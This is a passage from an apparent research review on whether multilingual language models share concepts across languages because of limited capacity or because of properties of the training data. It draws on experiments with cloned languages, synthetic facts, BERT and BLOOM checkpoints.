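Alignment can also improve without improving transfer. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 decoders with a billion parameters each on one or two languages and varied only the vocabulary. In one set of models, 419 languages shared a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens. In others, the vocabulary covered 20, 5 or 2 languages. With fewer languages in the vocabulary, sentences generally matched their translations much better in the early and middle layers. For English and German, the first layer where at least 90% of sentences matched their translations moved from 13 to 10.

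Von Rad and colleagues measured transfer by comparing each bilingual model's loss with that of a monolingual model trained on the same amount of text in the target language. The choice of vocabulary changed measured transfer by less than half a percentage point on average. So Dufter and Schütze's larger model could in principle have aligned its languages less well while transferring skills between them just as effectively, and K and colleagues' larger models could have transferred more without better alignment. Neither study reports both alignment and transfer for the same range of model sizes, so we don't know whether either of these happened.

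The choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because larger models can also have better alignment, as Kesen and colleagues found in the middle layers of their pixel models.

### A possible middle range

Both BERT results could be right if sharing is greatest at an intermediate size. A very small model would learn too little about meaning to represent what the languages have in common. A model that is very large relative to its training text could memorize each language separately, at least until late in training. Dufter and Schütze nearly propose this. They interpret the curse of multilinguality as a need for a minimum number of parameters, and suggest that too many can also harm multilinguality.

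*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) gives a mathematical argument for such a range. It analyzes a simple network that performs k prediction tasks. A shared module turns each input into r numbers, and each task has its own weights for turning those numbers into an answer. When r is at least k, each task can have one of the numbers to itself. The network can then reach the lowest possible error on the training data by giving every task the solution it would have found alone, so the tasks don't help each other. When r is smaller than k, the tasks have to share numbers, which helps them if they are similar enough and harms them if they are not. Wu and colleagues conclude that developers should make the shared module small enough to force transfer, but not so small that the tasks interfere.

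If we treat each language as a task, this is close to the claim that sharing requires a shortage of capacity. But the proof is about the solution with the lowest training error in a simple model. A transformer may share concepts across languages long before it reaches its lowest training error, or fail to share them even when sharing would help.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021) reports that networks trained on several kinds of data generally had more positive transfer and less interference as their capacity grew. Transfer kept rising with capacity, though by smaller amounts, so it did not peak. The cloned-language experiments by Schäfer and colleagues also show no peak at the middle size. When one clone was much rarer than the other, the rare one benefited less in the 85-million-parameter model than in the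 models with 11 million and 303 million parameters.

A middle range therefore remains a conjecture. Testing it would require training models of many sizes on several amounts of text, tuning the learning rate for each, and measuring both alignment and transfer. Even if very large models do share less, the effect may rarely matter in practice. Dufter and Schütze doubt that it would be easy to build a model with too many parameters for Wikipedia in 104 languages, and think that Google's multilingual BERT, with 178 million parameters, may have had too few.

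## Training on many copies of one language

If limited capacity is enough to cause sharing, a model with too few parameters to learn each of its languages separately should merge them, at least when the languages have identical structure. Howe and Wingate tested this more directly than the BERT studies did. They trained decoders of six sizes on up to eight cloned languages, with enough text that no model had spare capacity.

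### One text collection as up to eight languages

Howe and Wingate cloned English by renumbering its tokens, as Dufter and Schütze did, but made as many as eight copies. The vocabulary has V = 16,384 tokens, and token t becomes token jV + t in copy j, counting copies from 0. If "apple" is token 500 in copy 0, it is 16,884 in copy 1 and 33,268 in copy 2. Each copy gets an equal share of the training text, and matching tokens again start with unrelated random vectors.

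With a single copy, the models have between 1.1 million and about 1 billion parameters. Each trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences of 64 tokens, or about 131 billion tokens of web text in total. That is between 6 and 5,000 times the amount usually considered optimal for models of these sizes. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, even the largest model could memorize less than a twentieth of a bit per training token.

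Adding copies enlarges the vocabulary tables but not the layers that process the text. For example, the model with 14.7 million parameters grows to 73.4 million with eight copies, but its processing layers still have 6.3 million. So if models with more copies do worse, it isn't because they have fewer parameters in total.

### The cost of extra copies

Howe and Wingate measure how much the extra copies slow training. They choose a target loss and divide the number of steps that a model trained on several copies of the language needs to reach it by the number that a single-copy model needs. In their example, which uses a target of 4.5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the model with 41.9 million parameters needed 5.0 times as many steps with eight copies as with one.

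If the model learned the eight copies independently, the 1/ε calculation given earlier would suggest a slowdown of 8. At a slowdown of 5.0, the model has seen 5/8 as much text in each copy as the single-copy model needed, so learning one copy may have helped a little with learning the others. But we can't be sure, because a step with an eighth as many examples of a copy may produce more than an eighth as much progress on it.

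Models with more copies may never reach harder targets, because they level off at a higher loss. Howe and Wingate found that the final loss rose with the number of copies at every model size. In the 14.7-million-parameter model, it was 3.93 nats with one copy (a perplexity of 51), 4.09 with two (about 60) and about 4.35 with eight (about 78).

More parameters did not remove the extra loss from training on two copies, which was about 0.15 nats in both the 14.7-million-parameter model and the one with about a billion. But even the larger model had far too little capacity for 131 billion tokens, so this doesn't show what would happen with enough capacity for both copies. The larger model may also have been further from convergence than the smaller one, in which case some of its extra loss would come from having less text in each copy.

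A model trained on two copies of a language sees only half as much text in each, and that alone could raise its loss. To check this, Howe and Wingate trained the 14.7-million-parameter model on data that was always half English. The other half used a separate vocabulary and was Russian, a second copy of English, random tokens with realistic frequencies, or random tokens with equal frequencies. With Russian or a second copy of English, the model fell behind an English-only model and levelled off at a higher loss in English. With either kind of random tokens, it kept up with the English-only model.

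So the smaller amount of English can't explain the higher plateau. The second language hurt the models because it had structure to learn, while noise has almost none. This is good evidence that the models were short of capacity. They still didn't merge two copies of the same language.

### A shared solution that training did not find

The models kept the copies separate even though their design allowed a shared solution, as Howe and Wingate showed with two demonstrations.

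One method gave matching tokens the same starting vector in every copy and then let training change each vector independently. At 14.7 million parameters, models trained on two and eight copies learned as quickly as the single-copy model and reached the same final loss. With two copies, the method also worked in three smaller models.

In the other, they trained a model on a single copy for a million steps and then duplicated its vocabulary tables to make two, four or eight copies. The loss jumped at first, partly because the model divides the probability of each word equally among c tokens with identical vectors, which adds ln c to the loss, or 2.08 nats for eight copies. To remove this part of the jump, the model only has to learn to continue in the copy it has been reading. The loss recovered within about 2,000 further steps and then matched the original plateau.

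These models therefore had enough capacity to perform as well on eight copies as on one. Gradient descent could keep a shared solution when it started near one, but it did not find one within a million steps when it started from unrelated vectors. The capacity explanation depends on training finding the solution that uses less capacity, which did not happen here.

One possible reason is that nothing in the text connects the copies. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) also gave every token a duplicate, but they chose between the two versions at random for each token in a passage. Both versions of "dog" therefore appeared next to the same words. The model largely merged them, with an average cosine of about 0.8 between the vectors of matching tokens. It needed only about 17% more text than a model without duplicates.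 When Schäfer and colleagues kept two clones in separate passages, the cosine was only 0.02 with the same model design and amount of text.

When the copies appear in separate passages, the two versions of "dog" have no neighbours in common. To match them, the model has to learn that "dog" is related to "bark" and "leash" in one copy as some other token is related to two others in the second copy. The versions of "bark" and "leash" have no neighbours in common either, so the model has to match them in the same way.

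In some data, even a complete set of relations between tokens doesn't determine which tokens match across languages. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on arithmetic in two languages with no tokens in common. The numbers ran from 0 to 112 and then wrapped around. When the model learned only addition, it represented the answers in both languages in nearly the same small set of directions, but matching numbers had an average cosine of only 0.015. Addition alone doesn't determine the match, because if a + b = c, doubling all three numbers gives another correct sum. The second language's "10" could therefore just as well correspond to the first language's "5". There are 12,656 relabelings that keep every sum correct. When the model also had to name the larger of two numbers, only the true match was possible, and the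 average cosine rose to 0.843 in a model of the same size.

English probably has no such symmetry, because words differ in how often they occur and which words they appear with. Gaber and colleagues found that the token vectors of two English copies had a similar overall arrangement, and that a linear transformation could align much of one with the other. The model had thus learned much of what it needed to match the copies, but matching tokens still had unrelated vectors.

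Gaber and colleagues also found that training can partly undo a match. They gave matching tokens identical starting vectors in a 360-million-parameter model and measured how much a fact stated in one copy helped with questions in the other. It helped 78.6% as much as the same fact stated in the language of the question. When they forced 99.9% of each pair of vectors to stay identical throughout training, this rose to 99.0%. Their finding is less favourable than Howe and Wingate's, perhaps because a model can get worse at transferring individual facts without its overall loss rising noticeably.

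### Translation pairs, weight decay and a contrastive objective

If a model fails to share concepts between copies because nothing in the data links them, adding links should help. Howe and Wingate replaced up to three quarters of the training data with translation pairs, each containing the same short text in one copy and then another, within one sequence. In the 14.7-million-parameter models they tested, the loss on the second text in each pair fell below 0.04 nats within about 60,000 steps, so the models could translate almost perfectly.

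But for most numbers of copies, translation hardly reduced the loss on ordinary text, and sometimes increased it. The models had learned which tokens matched but did not use this when they read a single copy. They may have solved translation by looking up each token in the first half and writing its counterpart, which requires no change in how they process ordinary text.

With eight copies, however, the loss on ordinary text fell sharply once translation pairs made up at least half of the data. The billion-parameter model showed the same drop. Its extra loss was 0.35 to 0.44 nats when translation made up a quarter of the data or less, and 0.19 to 0.24 nats when it made up half or more. With two copies, more translation data raised this model's extra loss from 0.15 to 0.24 nats.

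Howe and Wingate then added weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step unless training on the data counteracts it. Without translation pairs, it made almost no difference. When pairs made up three quarters of the data, strong weight decay made the change occur at six copies instead of eight, and the final loss with six copies fell to about 4.07 nats. With five copies, the loss stayed at about 4.34 whatever the setting. The best result with eight copies was 4.035, lower than the 4.09 the same model reached with only two copies and no help.

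The strongest intervention was a contrastive objective. At each step, the model processed 32 texts in two copies of the language, and Howe and Wingate averaged its middle-layer activations over each text to produce a vector. The objective rewarded the model for making each text's vector more similar to the vector for the same text in the other copy than to those for the other 31 texts. The table shows the extra loss compared with a single-copy model, again with 14.7 million parameters. The first figures for six and eight copies are calculated from the reported percentages.

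| Copies | Extra loss without the objective (nats) | Extra loss with it (nats) | Cost recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.160 | none |
| 4 | 0.310 | 0.228 | 26% |
| 6 | about 0.37 | 0.063 | 83% |
| 8 | about 0.42 | 0.067 | 84% |

With this objective, the model predicted text better with eight copies than with two. Its middle-layer vectors for matching tokens also became much more similar at six and eight copies, so the improvement probably comes from sharing. The evidence for sharing is less clear with weight decay, because the vectors did not clearly become more similar at six copies even though the loss fell.

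The failure with two copies depends partly on the settings. When Howe and Wingate compared each text with 512 alternatives instead of 31, the objective recovered about 43% of the lost performance. Gaber and colleagues tried a related method on English and Arabic, and it raised the value of a fact in the other language only from 0.9% to 2.5%.

### Why the number of copies might matter

Sharing saves more capacity when there are more languages, so a model trained on eight copies is under more pressure to share than a model trained on two. This pressure alone did not make the models merge the copies, since models with eight copies and nothing linking them had the highest loss. But when translation pairs or the contrastive objective linked the copies, models with more copies made much better use of the link. This fits the weakest version of the capacity explanation, in which limited capacity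 encourages sharing but can't produce it alone. It also fits an explanation based on weight decay, if weight decay makes large separate solutions harder to maintain.

Howe and Wingate don't have a definite explanation for the pattern, and the number of copies changes more than the pressure on capacity. With eight copies, each gets an eighth of the text, so the separate solutions the model would have to give up may be less developed. The number of translation directions also rises from two with two copies to 56 with eight. Learning each direction separately would be wasteful, whereas a common representation needs only one mapping into it and one out of it for each copy. Translation could therefore encourage sharing even in a model with ample capacity to learn eight copies of English separately.

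The results at a billion parameters also make it less likely that models improve simply when capacity pressure passes a threshold. The billion-parameter model's processing layers have almost 150 times as many parameters as those of the 14.7-million-parameter model, yet with eight copies, both models improved once translation made up half of the data. If capacity pressure determined when models improved, the larger model should have needed more translation data or more copies. This is only modest evidence, because both models were far too small for their training text, and Howe and Wingate tested only a few different numbers of copies with the larger model.

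Schäfer and colleagues found a similar dependence on the number of copies without adding any link between the copies. With two equally common clones, each made the model slightly worse at the other. With ten, the model did as well in each clone as a single-language model trained on about 1.7 times as much of that clone's text. They presume that limited capacity led the model to reuse its machinery across clones. However, the ten-clone model also trained for ten times as many steps as a single-language model given only one clone's text, and its shared layers could have learned something useful from all ten clones' text without matching words between clones.

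### English and Chinese

Cloned languages are artificial, so Howe and Wingate also devised a way to estimate how much a model shares between real ones. They train three models of the same design:

- one on English alone
- one on English and Chinese with an ordinary common vocabulary
- one on English and Chinese with completely separate vocabularies

The English-only model shows how well the network can predict English when it can use all its capacity for that language. The model with separate vocabularies is the reference for no sharing. The closer the ordinary bilingual model's English loss is to that of the English-only model, the more it shares. If the English-only model has a loss of 3.0 and the model with separate vocabularies has a loss of 3.4, an ordinary bilingual model with a loss of 3.3 has recovered a quarter of the possible benefit.

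Howe and Wingate trained models of four sizes, from 87 to 620 million parameters, on 767 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. At every size, the ordinary bilingual model was much closer to the bilingual model with separate vocabularies than to the English-only model, and the small gap between the two bilingual models shrank during training. They conclude that small models learn the two languages almost entirely separately early in training. They make no claim about larger models or longer training, because their runs lasted only 5,000 steps and the larger models were especially undertrained.

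The model with separate vocabularies is an imperfect reference, though, because its languages still use the same processing layers, and K and colleagues found considerable transfer between languages with no characters in common. If both bilingual models shared concepts to the same degree, their losses would also be close. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that shared tokens contributed little than that the model shared nothing between languages.

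An ordinary model can even do worse than one with separate vocabularies. In another experiment, Howe and Wingate presented facts about 15,000 invented people as short biographies and as questions with answers. They chose the number of people so that a model with 35 million parameters could not easily memorize everything. Trained on biographies alone, the model recalled 83.8% of the facts in that format. Trained on both formats, it recalled 51.5% of the facts in biography format with separate vocabularies and 18.8% with a common one, although it answered nearly all the questions correctly in both cases. Even though the model was short of capacity and both formats contained the same facts and used the same words, it used most of its capacity for the questions instead of storing each fact once for both formats.

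### Why the small BERT behaved differently

In 2020, Dufter and Schütze trained a small BERT with under a million parameters that aligned two copies of English well. Howe and Wingate's training may have made alignment harder to find. Their 64-token sequences gave the model little context for learning how words are related. They also used a low learning rate, 0.00002, which may have kept the vectors close to their unrelated starting values. They ran most experiments only once, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

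But neither short sequences nor a low learning rate can be the only obstacle. Gaber and colleagues used sequences of 2,048 tokens, learning rates at least five times higher, and weight decay, but their models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters still didn't transfer facts between two copies of English. They tested only two copies, so we don't know whether models of those sizes would merge eight.

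The small BERT's languages were connected in more ways. They shared position vectors and special tokens, words were occasionally replaced with words from the other language, and the training text was parallel. When Dufter and Schütze gave each language its own position vectors and a different half of the New Testament, the alignment score fell from .70 to .07. The languages were then mostly separate in this model too, even though it had few parameters.

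These aids may not explain the whole difference. Translation pairs link two copies more explicitly than an occasional replaced word, yet they didn't help Howe and Wingate's models when there were only two copies. The BERT aids were present in ordinary text, where the model couldn't treat them as a separate task. The small BERT also had only 2,048 pairs of tokens to match instead of 16,384, went through the same small text 100 times, and used a learning rate 100 times higher than Howe and Wingate's. Any of these differences could have made the matching easier to find, but neither study tests them one at a time in the other's setup.

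## How the training data decides between shared and separate representations

When researchers kept a model's size fixed and changed only its training data, the results ranged from nearly complete sharing of concepts across languages to almost none. If capacity were the deciding factor, models of the same size with the same amount to learn should have shared to about the same degree.

### Facts in two artificial languages

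Blum and colleagues trained models that typically have about two million parameters in six layers. The training data are sentences about when and where invented people were born and died. Each "language" is a set of sentence templates made of random tokens, usually five templates for each type of fact, with gaps for the person and the answer. By default, the two languages' templates share no tokens, but names, cities and years are written the same way in both.

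The researchers expressed some events in both languages and the rest in only one. They varied the proportion of these parallel events from 0% to 30% and kept the total number of training examples constant. Then they tested whether the models could complete facts in one language that they had seen only in the other. All the models recalled more than 99% of facts in the original language, so low accuracy in the other language doesn't mean that a model failed to learn the facts.

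To measure sharing inside the model, Blum and colleagues defined a unification score:

U = average over facts of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

X stands for the sentences that express a fact in one language, and Y for those that express it in the other. The similarity, sim, is the average cosine between the model's activations just before the answer. If sentences about Alice's birthplace have an average cosine of 0.8 within a language and 0.4 across languages, the score for this fact is 0.5. A score of 1 means the language makes no difference.

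Across training runs, the score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. A version that compares gradients (the changes each sentence would make to the parameters) reached 0.94. Some of this correlation arises because runs with more parallel events had both higher scores and higher accuracy. But the score also helped pick good models from 110 runs that differed in other ways too, such as the balance between the languages, and it did about as well as a small test of cross-language recall. The score is meaningful only after some training, because an untrained model treats all sentences alike and also scores about 1.

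### What the models learn first

Blum and colleagues compared two models trained on the same facts, one with 30% parallel events and one with 8%. Early in training, the first developed shared representations and the second separate ones. Around checkpoint 564, the activations of the 8% model grouped sentences by language more than by meaning. This did not happen in the 30% model, which eventually recalled every fact in both languages. Checkpoint 564 is very early, since some of the study's later comparisons use checkpoint 40,000. Training ten times as long did not improve generalization.

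Blum and colleagues attribute the split to the order in which gradient descent learns regularities. They cite work by Andrew Saxe and others showing that networks first learn the features that explain the most variation in the data, such as the difference between plants and animals, and later learn finer ones, such as the difference between birds and fish.

Language can be one of these early features. For example, 80% of Greek sentences about birthplaces might end in "Athens" and the rest in "Paris", with the proportions reversed in French. A model that has learned nothing about individual people could then predict the city correctly 80% of the time from the language alone, instead of 50%. This lowers its uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. The model can learn this rule from every sentence in the data, but it can learn where Alice was born from only a few. It therefore learns to separate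 the languages first, and may then store each fact in a form it can use in only one language.

Once a model has learned where everyone was born, the language no longer helps it predict the answer, but the separation between languages remains. In a model trained without parallel events on data where the language was a good clue, the share of activation variation due to language rose quickly and then fell, but stayed higher than in a model trained on balanced data.

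### Informativeness and extractability

Blum and colleagues identify two properties of the training data that lead to separate representations. The language of an input is informative if knowing it helps to predict the answer, and extractable if the model can easily detect it.

One experiment varied informativeness by adding new single-language events to a dataset in two ways. Suppose the answer "1911" occurs 60 times in one language and 40 times in the other. The balanced version adds 20 new events with this answer to the language that has fewer, for 60 in each. The imbalanced version adds the same 20 events to the other language, for 80 and 40. Both versions contain the same events, so a model of a given size has the same number of facts to store. Models trained on the imbalanced version consistently generalized worst. Balancing the answers helped even when there were no parallel events.

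The researchers varied extractability by changing how they split text into tokens. With one token per word, almost every word in a template identifies the language. With one token per character and all templates in lowercase, the model has to combine many tokens to recognize the language, and these models had the highest accuracy for a given proportion of parallel events. Accuracy was lower when the researchers used capitals for one language's templates, although the tokenizer and the facts were the same.

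However, using capitals gives the model an easy way to detect the language and also removes shared tokens, because the templates no longer have characters in common. Shared tokens could themselves matter. In *An In-Vitro Study on Cross-Lingual Generalization in Language Models*, Cosma (2026) generated pairs of artificial languages with the same grammar and meanings, and withheld a quarter of the property words in the rarer language from training. In 700 runs, models with smaller vocabularies were often better at producing the missing words. A small vocabulary splits words into fragments that occur in both languages, while a large one tends to turn whole words into tokens that only one language uses. Cosma attributes the result to the shared fragments, and found that models did better on words that shared more fragments with words they had seen.

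Another experiment by Blum and colleagues separates the explanations somewhat better. They let templates in both languages use the same tokens, so that no single token revealed the language, and increased the number of templates. The larger number made it harder for the model to learn which templates belonged together, and generalization improved substantially.

Evidence from real languages is harder to interpret. In four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, Blum and colleagues found that the more tokens a language shared with English, the more consistent the models' answers in that language were with their English answers, with an average correlation of 0.69. But languages with similar vocabularies are often related or use the same script, so this correlation doesn't isolate the effect of extractability.

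In the bilingual models that von Rad and colleagues trained, French benefited most from added English, German was about neutral, and Arabic and Chinese did worse. The order was the same with all four types of vocabulary. Extractability could explain this order, since a different script immediately reveals the language, but Arabic and Chinese are also unrelated to English, which could explain it too. Extractability fits less well with the better alignment in models with more vocabulary per language, because a larger vocabulary should make a language easier to detect. Very small vocabularies may have cut words into fragments too short to carry much meaning, so the model needed several layers to combine them.

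### Sharing some concepts but not others

A single model can share one kind of concept across languages and keep another separate. One model trained by Blum and colleagues had perfect cross-language recall for years but not for cities. The language was more informative about the city than about the year, which may explain the difference. The data had 100 cities but only 20 birth years and 30 death years, so each city appeared less often, and chance differences between the languages are relatively larger for rare answers.

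Riemenschneider and Frank deliberately produced a similar difference in their arithmetic models. Addition doesn't determine which numbers match across the two languages, but zero can be identified from subtraction because any number minus itself is zero. After the models learned both operations, the representations of matching answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 for zero and 0.03 for all other numbers. They then trained a classifier in one language to detect whether an answer was zero, and it was right 81% of the time in the other language. A classifier for the answer "one" was right 52% of the time, where chance is 50%.

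They also trained models on a duplicate of the addition task to check whether having more to learn was enough to align the numbers. It wasn't, as the average cosine was only 0.003.

A shortage of parameters affects the whole model, so it can't explain by itself why the model shares zero but not one. It might help explain this if sharing zero saved more capacity than sharing one, or if the shared representation of zero were easier to find. But the numbers in these experiments all belong to the same system and occur in the same kinds of equations, so it is hard to see why sharing zero would save much more. The relations in the data are a better explanation because they make only zero identifiable.

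### Did ten times as many facts create a shortage?

Blum and colleagues also trained models on ten times as many events, and generalization did not improve. The models probably still had plenty of capacity, so this is weak evidence against the capacity account, which predicts more sharing when a model has more to store.

The sample dataset in the study has 2,000 events, each with a city and a year. Choosing one of 100 cities takes 6.6 bits, and choosing one of 20 or 30 years takes 4.3 or 4.9 bits. All the answers together therefore take about 22,500 bits, and separate copies for two languages take 45,000. The models saw most facts several hundred times, so by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate they could store between 1 and 2 bits per parameter. At the lower rate, that makes two million bits:

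| Model and data | Two separate copies (bits) | Storage at 1 bit per parameter | Proportion filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million parameters, 2,000 events | 45,000 | 2,000,000 | 2% |
| 2 million parameters, 20,000 events | 450,000 | 2,000,000 | 23% |
| 200,000 parameters, 2,000 events | 45,000 | 200,000 | 23% |
| 200,000 parameters, 20,000 events | 450,000 | 200,000 | 225% |

These estimates leave out the storage the model needs to recognize names and templates, but the first three rows still show plenty of spare capacity. Training on ten times as many facts therefore hardly tests the effect of limited capacity. Blum and colleagues also tried models with a tenth of the usual number of parameters and models with ten times as many. They report that size made no substantial difference, but give no figures. The smaller models would also have had spare capacity with the usual number of events.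 Only a small model trained on the larger dataset would have run short, and the study doesn't report that combination.

Some of the models in the study had enough capacity to store both languages' facts separately many times over, and they still unified them. Sharing therefore doesn't require a shortage of parameters, at least for simple facts whose names and answers look the same in both languages. But the study can't show whether a shortage would have increased sharing.

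### One dominant clone

In their cloned-language experiments, Schäfer and colleagues varied the relative amount of each language but not its content. They trained their main model, which had 85 million parameters, on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. They assigned each sequence at random to one of two clones, so neither clone had its own subject matter.

The table shows the results of changing the split or the order. Lower perplexity means better predictions. The last column shows how much text a model trained only on the second clone would need to match the result, as a multiple of the amount the bilingual model was trained on in that clone.

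| Split between the clones | Perplexity, clone 1 | Perplexity, clone 2 | Text equivalent, clone 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 0.89 |
| 90/10 | 22.5 | 32.8 | 2.08 |
| 90/10, then 10/90 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 1.18 |
| 100/0, then 0/100 | over 1 billion | 31.4 | 0.47 |

With a 90/10 split, the rare clone had 120 million tokens, but the model predicted it as well as a single-language model trained on about 250 million. It predicted the dominant clone no worse than a model trained on the same amount of that clone alone. As the split became more unequal, the average cosine between matching token vectors rose from 0.02 to 0.28. In the tenth of the model's 12 layers, the similarity between activations for the same text in the two clones was 0.46 with an equal split and 0.90 with a 90/10 split. The cosine between the two clones' gradients rose from 0.07 to 0.53, so parameter updates from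 one clone became more useful for the other.

The equal split produced less sharing, whereas the capacity account would predict more. A model that learns two clones separately has more to store when both have plenty of text than when one is rare, so the equal split should have created more pressure to share.

The third row of the table is a stricter comparison because the model was trained on equal amounts of each clone overall, as with the constant 50/50 split, and only the order differed. The second clone improved a lot, and the first got slightly worse. With three times as much text, both clones had lower perplexity (21.5 and 19.3) than under the constant split (22.2 each). However, the training data must include some of both clones throughout. When the model was trained on only one and then only the other, it forgot the first almost completely.

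A plausible explanation is that the shared layers learn to process the dominant clone first, because it makes up nine out of ten examples. Gradient descent can then reduce the loss on the rare clone by moving its token vectors towards those the layers already handle. With an equal split, both clones develop at the same speed from unrelated vectors, so the layers don't learn either one early enough for the other to move towards it. Schäfer and colleagues did not test this mechanism directly, but one of their controls fits it. An unequal split did not align the clones in Word2Vec, which has no shared layers.

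The model may also separate the clones partly because each has its own tokens, so identifying a passage's clone narrows down the next token. With an equal split, this saves 1 bit per token. With a 90/10 split, it saves only 0.47 bits on average, because the model could usually guess the clone anyway. But with ten equal clones it saves 3.3 bits, and those clones helped one another more than two equal clones did, so this effect is at most part of the explanation.

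A dominant clone also helped when there were ten clones. When one clone made up half the text, the model reached a perplexity of about 33 on the other nine, which had 67 million tokens each. When the text was split equally, perplexity was worse, at about 36, even though each clone had 120 million tokens.

### Longer training, larger models and real languages

Longer training widened the difference between equal and unequal splits. With twice as much text, the rare clone's text equivalent rose from 2.08 to more than 3, while the text equivalent in the equal mixture fell. With four times as much text, the 90/10 model did better on both clones than the 50/50 model, even though it saw much less of the rare one. More text increases the pressure on a model of fixed size, and here that coincided with greater benefits from sharing in the unequal mixture and greater harm in the equal one.

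Model size had a less regular effect, and the rare clone gained least in the middle-sized model. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the rare clone may have gained in the small model because capacity was limited, and in the large model because that model generalized better. At 303 million parameters, the 90/10 model again did better on both clones than the 50/50 model.

The results for English and French are weaker. With a common vocabulary and a 90/10 split, French text was worth 1.27 times as much as in a French-only model, compared with 0.88 for an equal split. But activations for translated sentences were no more similar than with an equal split, and the benefit disappeared with longer training. Changing the split halfway through didn't improve both languages. Larger models increased the benefit, which almost doubled for the rarer language. The researchers suggest that models of this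 size may rely on surface patterns that clones share but real languages don't.

### What capacity could still explain

A defender of the capacity account can accept all of this and argue that the data determine whether training finds a shared solution, while a shortage of capacity determines how much the model gains from it. In the experiments by Blum and colleagues, models with separate representations still recalled nearly every fact in its original language. Separation did not harm them because they had room for both copies. The main model of Schäfer and colleagues had far less room. It could memorize about a quarter of a bit per token of its training text, assuming the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. Keeping two equal clones separate harmed this model.

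Limited capacity might also explain sharing that known features of the data do not. Leino and Tiedemann found that adding parallel text hardly changed the final alignment of their models. They suggest limited capacity as one possible reason why even the model trained without parallel text shared representations.

But a shortage of capacity did not lead the equal clones to share representations, and they harmed each other more as training text accumulated. The early split between languages in the synthetic-fact models is also hard to attribute to a shortage, because those models never filled their storage.

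Even if the model never runs out of capacity, limited capacity could still influence the early stages of training by slowing memorization, as in Song and Ye's experiments. With synthetic facts, slower memorization could favor either shared or separate representations. It would give the model more time to learn a representation that works in both languages, but also more time to rely on language as a clue before it has learned the facts.

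The best evidence for the capacity explanation suggests that data and capacity may interact. In Howe and Wingate's experiments with equal clones, translation pairs helped little with two clones but much more with eight, where sharing would save more capacity. A shortage of capacity may therefore make a model more likely to use a link that the data provide. An early split between representations may also be less permanent in larger models, since alignment between real languages can keep rising late in pretraining.

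Researchers could test this with little compute by using the small synthetic languages. They could train the 200,000-parameter model on 20,000 events, once with balanced answers and once with imbalanced ones, and compare it with larger models trained on the same data. If limited capacity can produce sharing by itself, the small model should unify its languages even when the answers are imbalanced. If limited capacity only strengthens a tendency that comes from the data, it should increase sharing mainly when the answers are balanced.

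## Sharing in multilingual models during training and across sizes

Experiments with small models and artificial languages can't show what happens in models that learn from ordinary text in dozens of languages. Some developers release their models in several sizes, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Researchers can use the checkpoints to follow how sharing develops, and compare the sizes to see whether it weakens as capacity grows.

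### From separate to shared concept neurons

In their 2025 study of compression, Riemenschneider and Frank hypothesized that a model first learns separate representations for each language, and that limited capacity forces it to merge them once it can't memorize any more. They mainly studied BLOOM-560M, a 24-layer model with 560 million parameters. BigScience, an open research collaboration, trained the BLOOM family of models on 46 natural languages. Riemenschneider and Frank repeated the main tests on the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM and on a 257-million-parameter model that they trained on 16 languages.

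They first tested how easily a probe could identify the language of a text from the model's activations. For each language, they took 100 sentences, picked one token at random from each, and trained a classifier for every layer on 80 of these tokens. When the language model had trained for 1,000 steps, the classifiers did well at all layers. After 400,000 steps, the classifier for the first layer was right only 57% of the time. Accuracy rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14, and then recovered. The last layers have to represent the language because the model needs it to choose the next word.

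Riemenschneider and Frank then looked for neurons that respond to particular concepts. They chose 200 word senses from WordNet, a database that separates the meanings of each word, so that "march" as an activity and "March" as a month count as different concepts. For each sense, they collected between 100 and 1,000 Wikipedia sentences that contain it and 1,000 that don't, and machine-translated them all into the other languages.

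For every neuron in the processing layers, they recorded its highest activation in each sentence. They scored each neuron by how well these values separated sentences with the concept from sentences without it. A neuron gets the top score of 1 if every sentence with the concept activates it more strongly than any sentence without the concept. Since both groups of sentences are in the same language, a neuron that only detects Spanish doesn't score well.

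This gives each language a list of every neuron's score for "earthquake". If the same neurons respond to earthquakes in Spanish and Hindi, the two lists correlate. The average correlation between languages was weak at step 1,000 and much stronger at step 400,000, and most of the rise came by step 100,000. In the end, any two languages shared about 83 of their 500 highest-scoring neurons for a concept. The model has roughly 100,000 neurons of this kind, so two random selections of 500 would share only two or three.

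Languages with the same script often aligned well, but so did Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, four related languages of southern India that each have their own script. Most of the shared neurons were in layers 10 to 17. The first layers also contained many concept neurons, but few of these were shared across languages, probably because they responded to particular words.

To test whether the concept neurons affect what the model writes, Riemenschneider and Frank selected the 500 best neurons for each concept using only Spanish sentences. They fixed each neuron at its median activation on the sentences with the concept and let the model write without a prompt, generating 100 texts for each of the 200 concepts. At step 10,000, the model wrote mostly in Spanish. At step 400,000, it wrote mostly in English. For example, fixing the "earthquake" neurons selected from Spanish sentences led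 to an English report about earthquakes in Japan.

By then, the neurons seem to have represented the concept but not the language, so the model wrote in the language it had seen most. Neurons selected from Chinese text showed the same trend. Those selected from Swahili text produced little Swahili at any checkpoint, so for rare languages the output is weak evidence of when sharing began. Riemenschneider and Frank automatically counted how many texts were in each language but only gave examples of the topics, so it is also unclear how often the steering produced the intended concept.

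### Alignment without a shortage

These results fit the compression hypothesis, because the model went from separate representations to shared ones. But they don't isolate the effect of capacity, since a model with unlimited capacity could develop in the same way. Even that model would have to learn how people use the Spanish word "terremoto" before it could discover that the word behaves like "earthquake".

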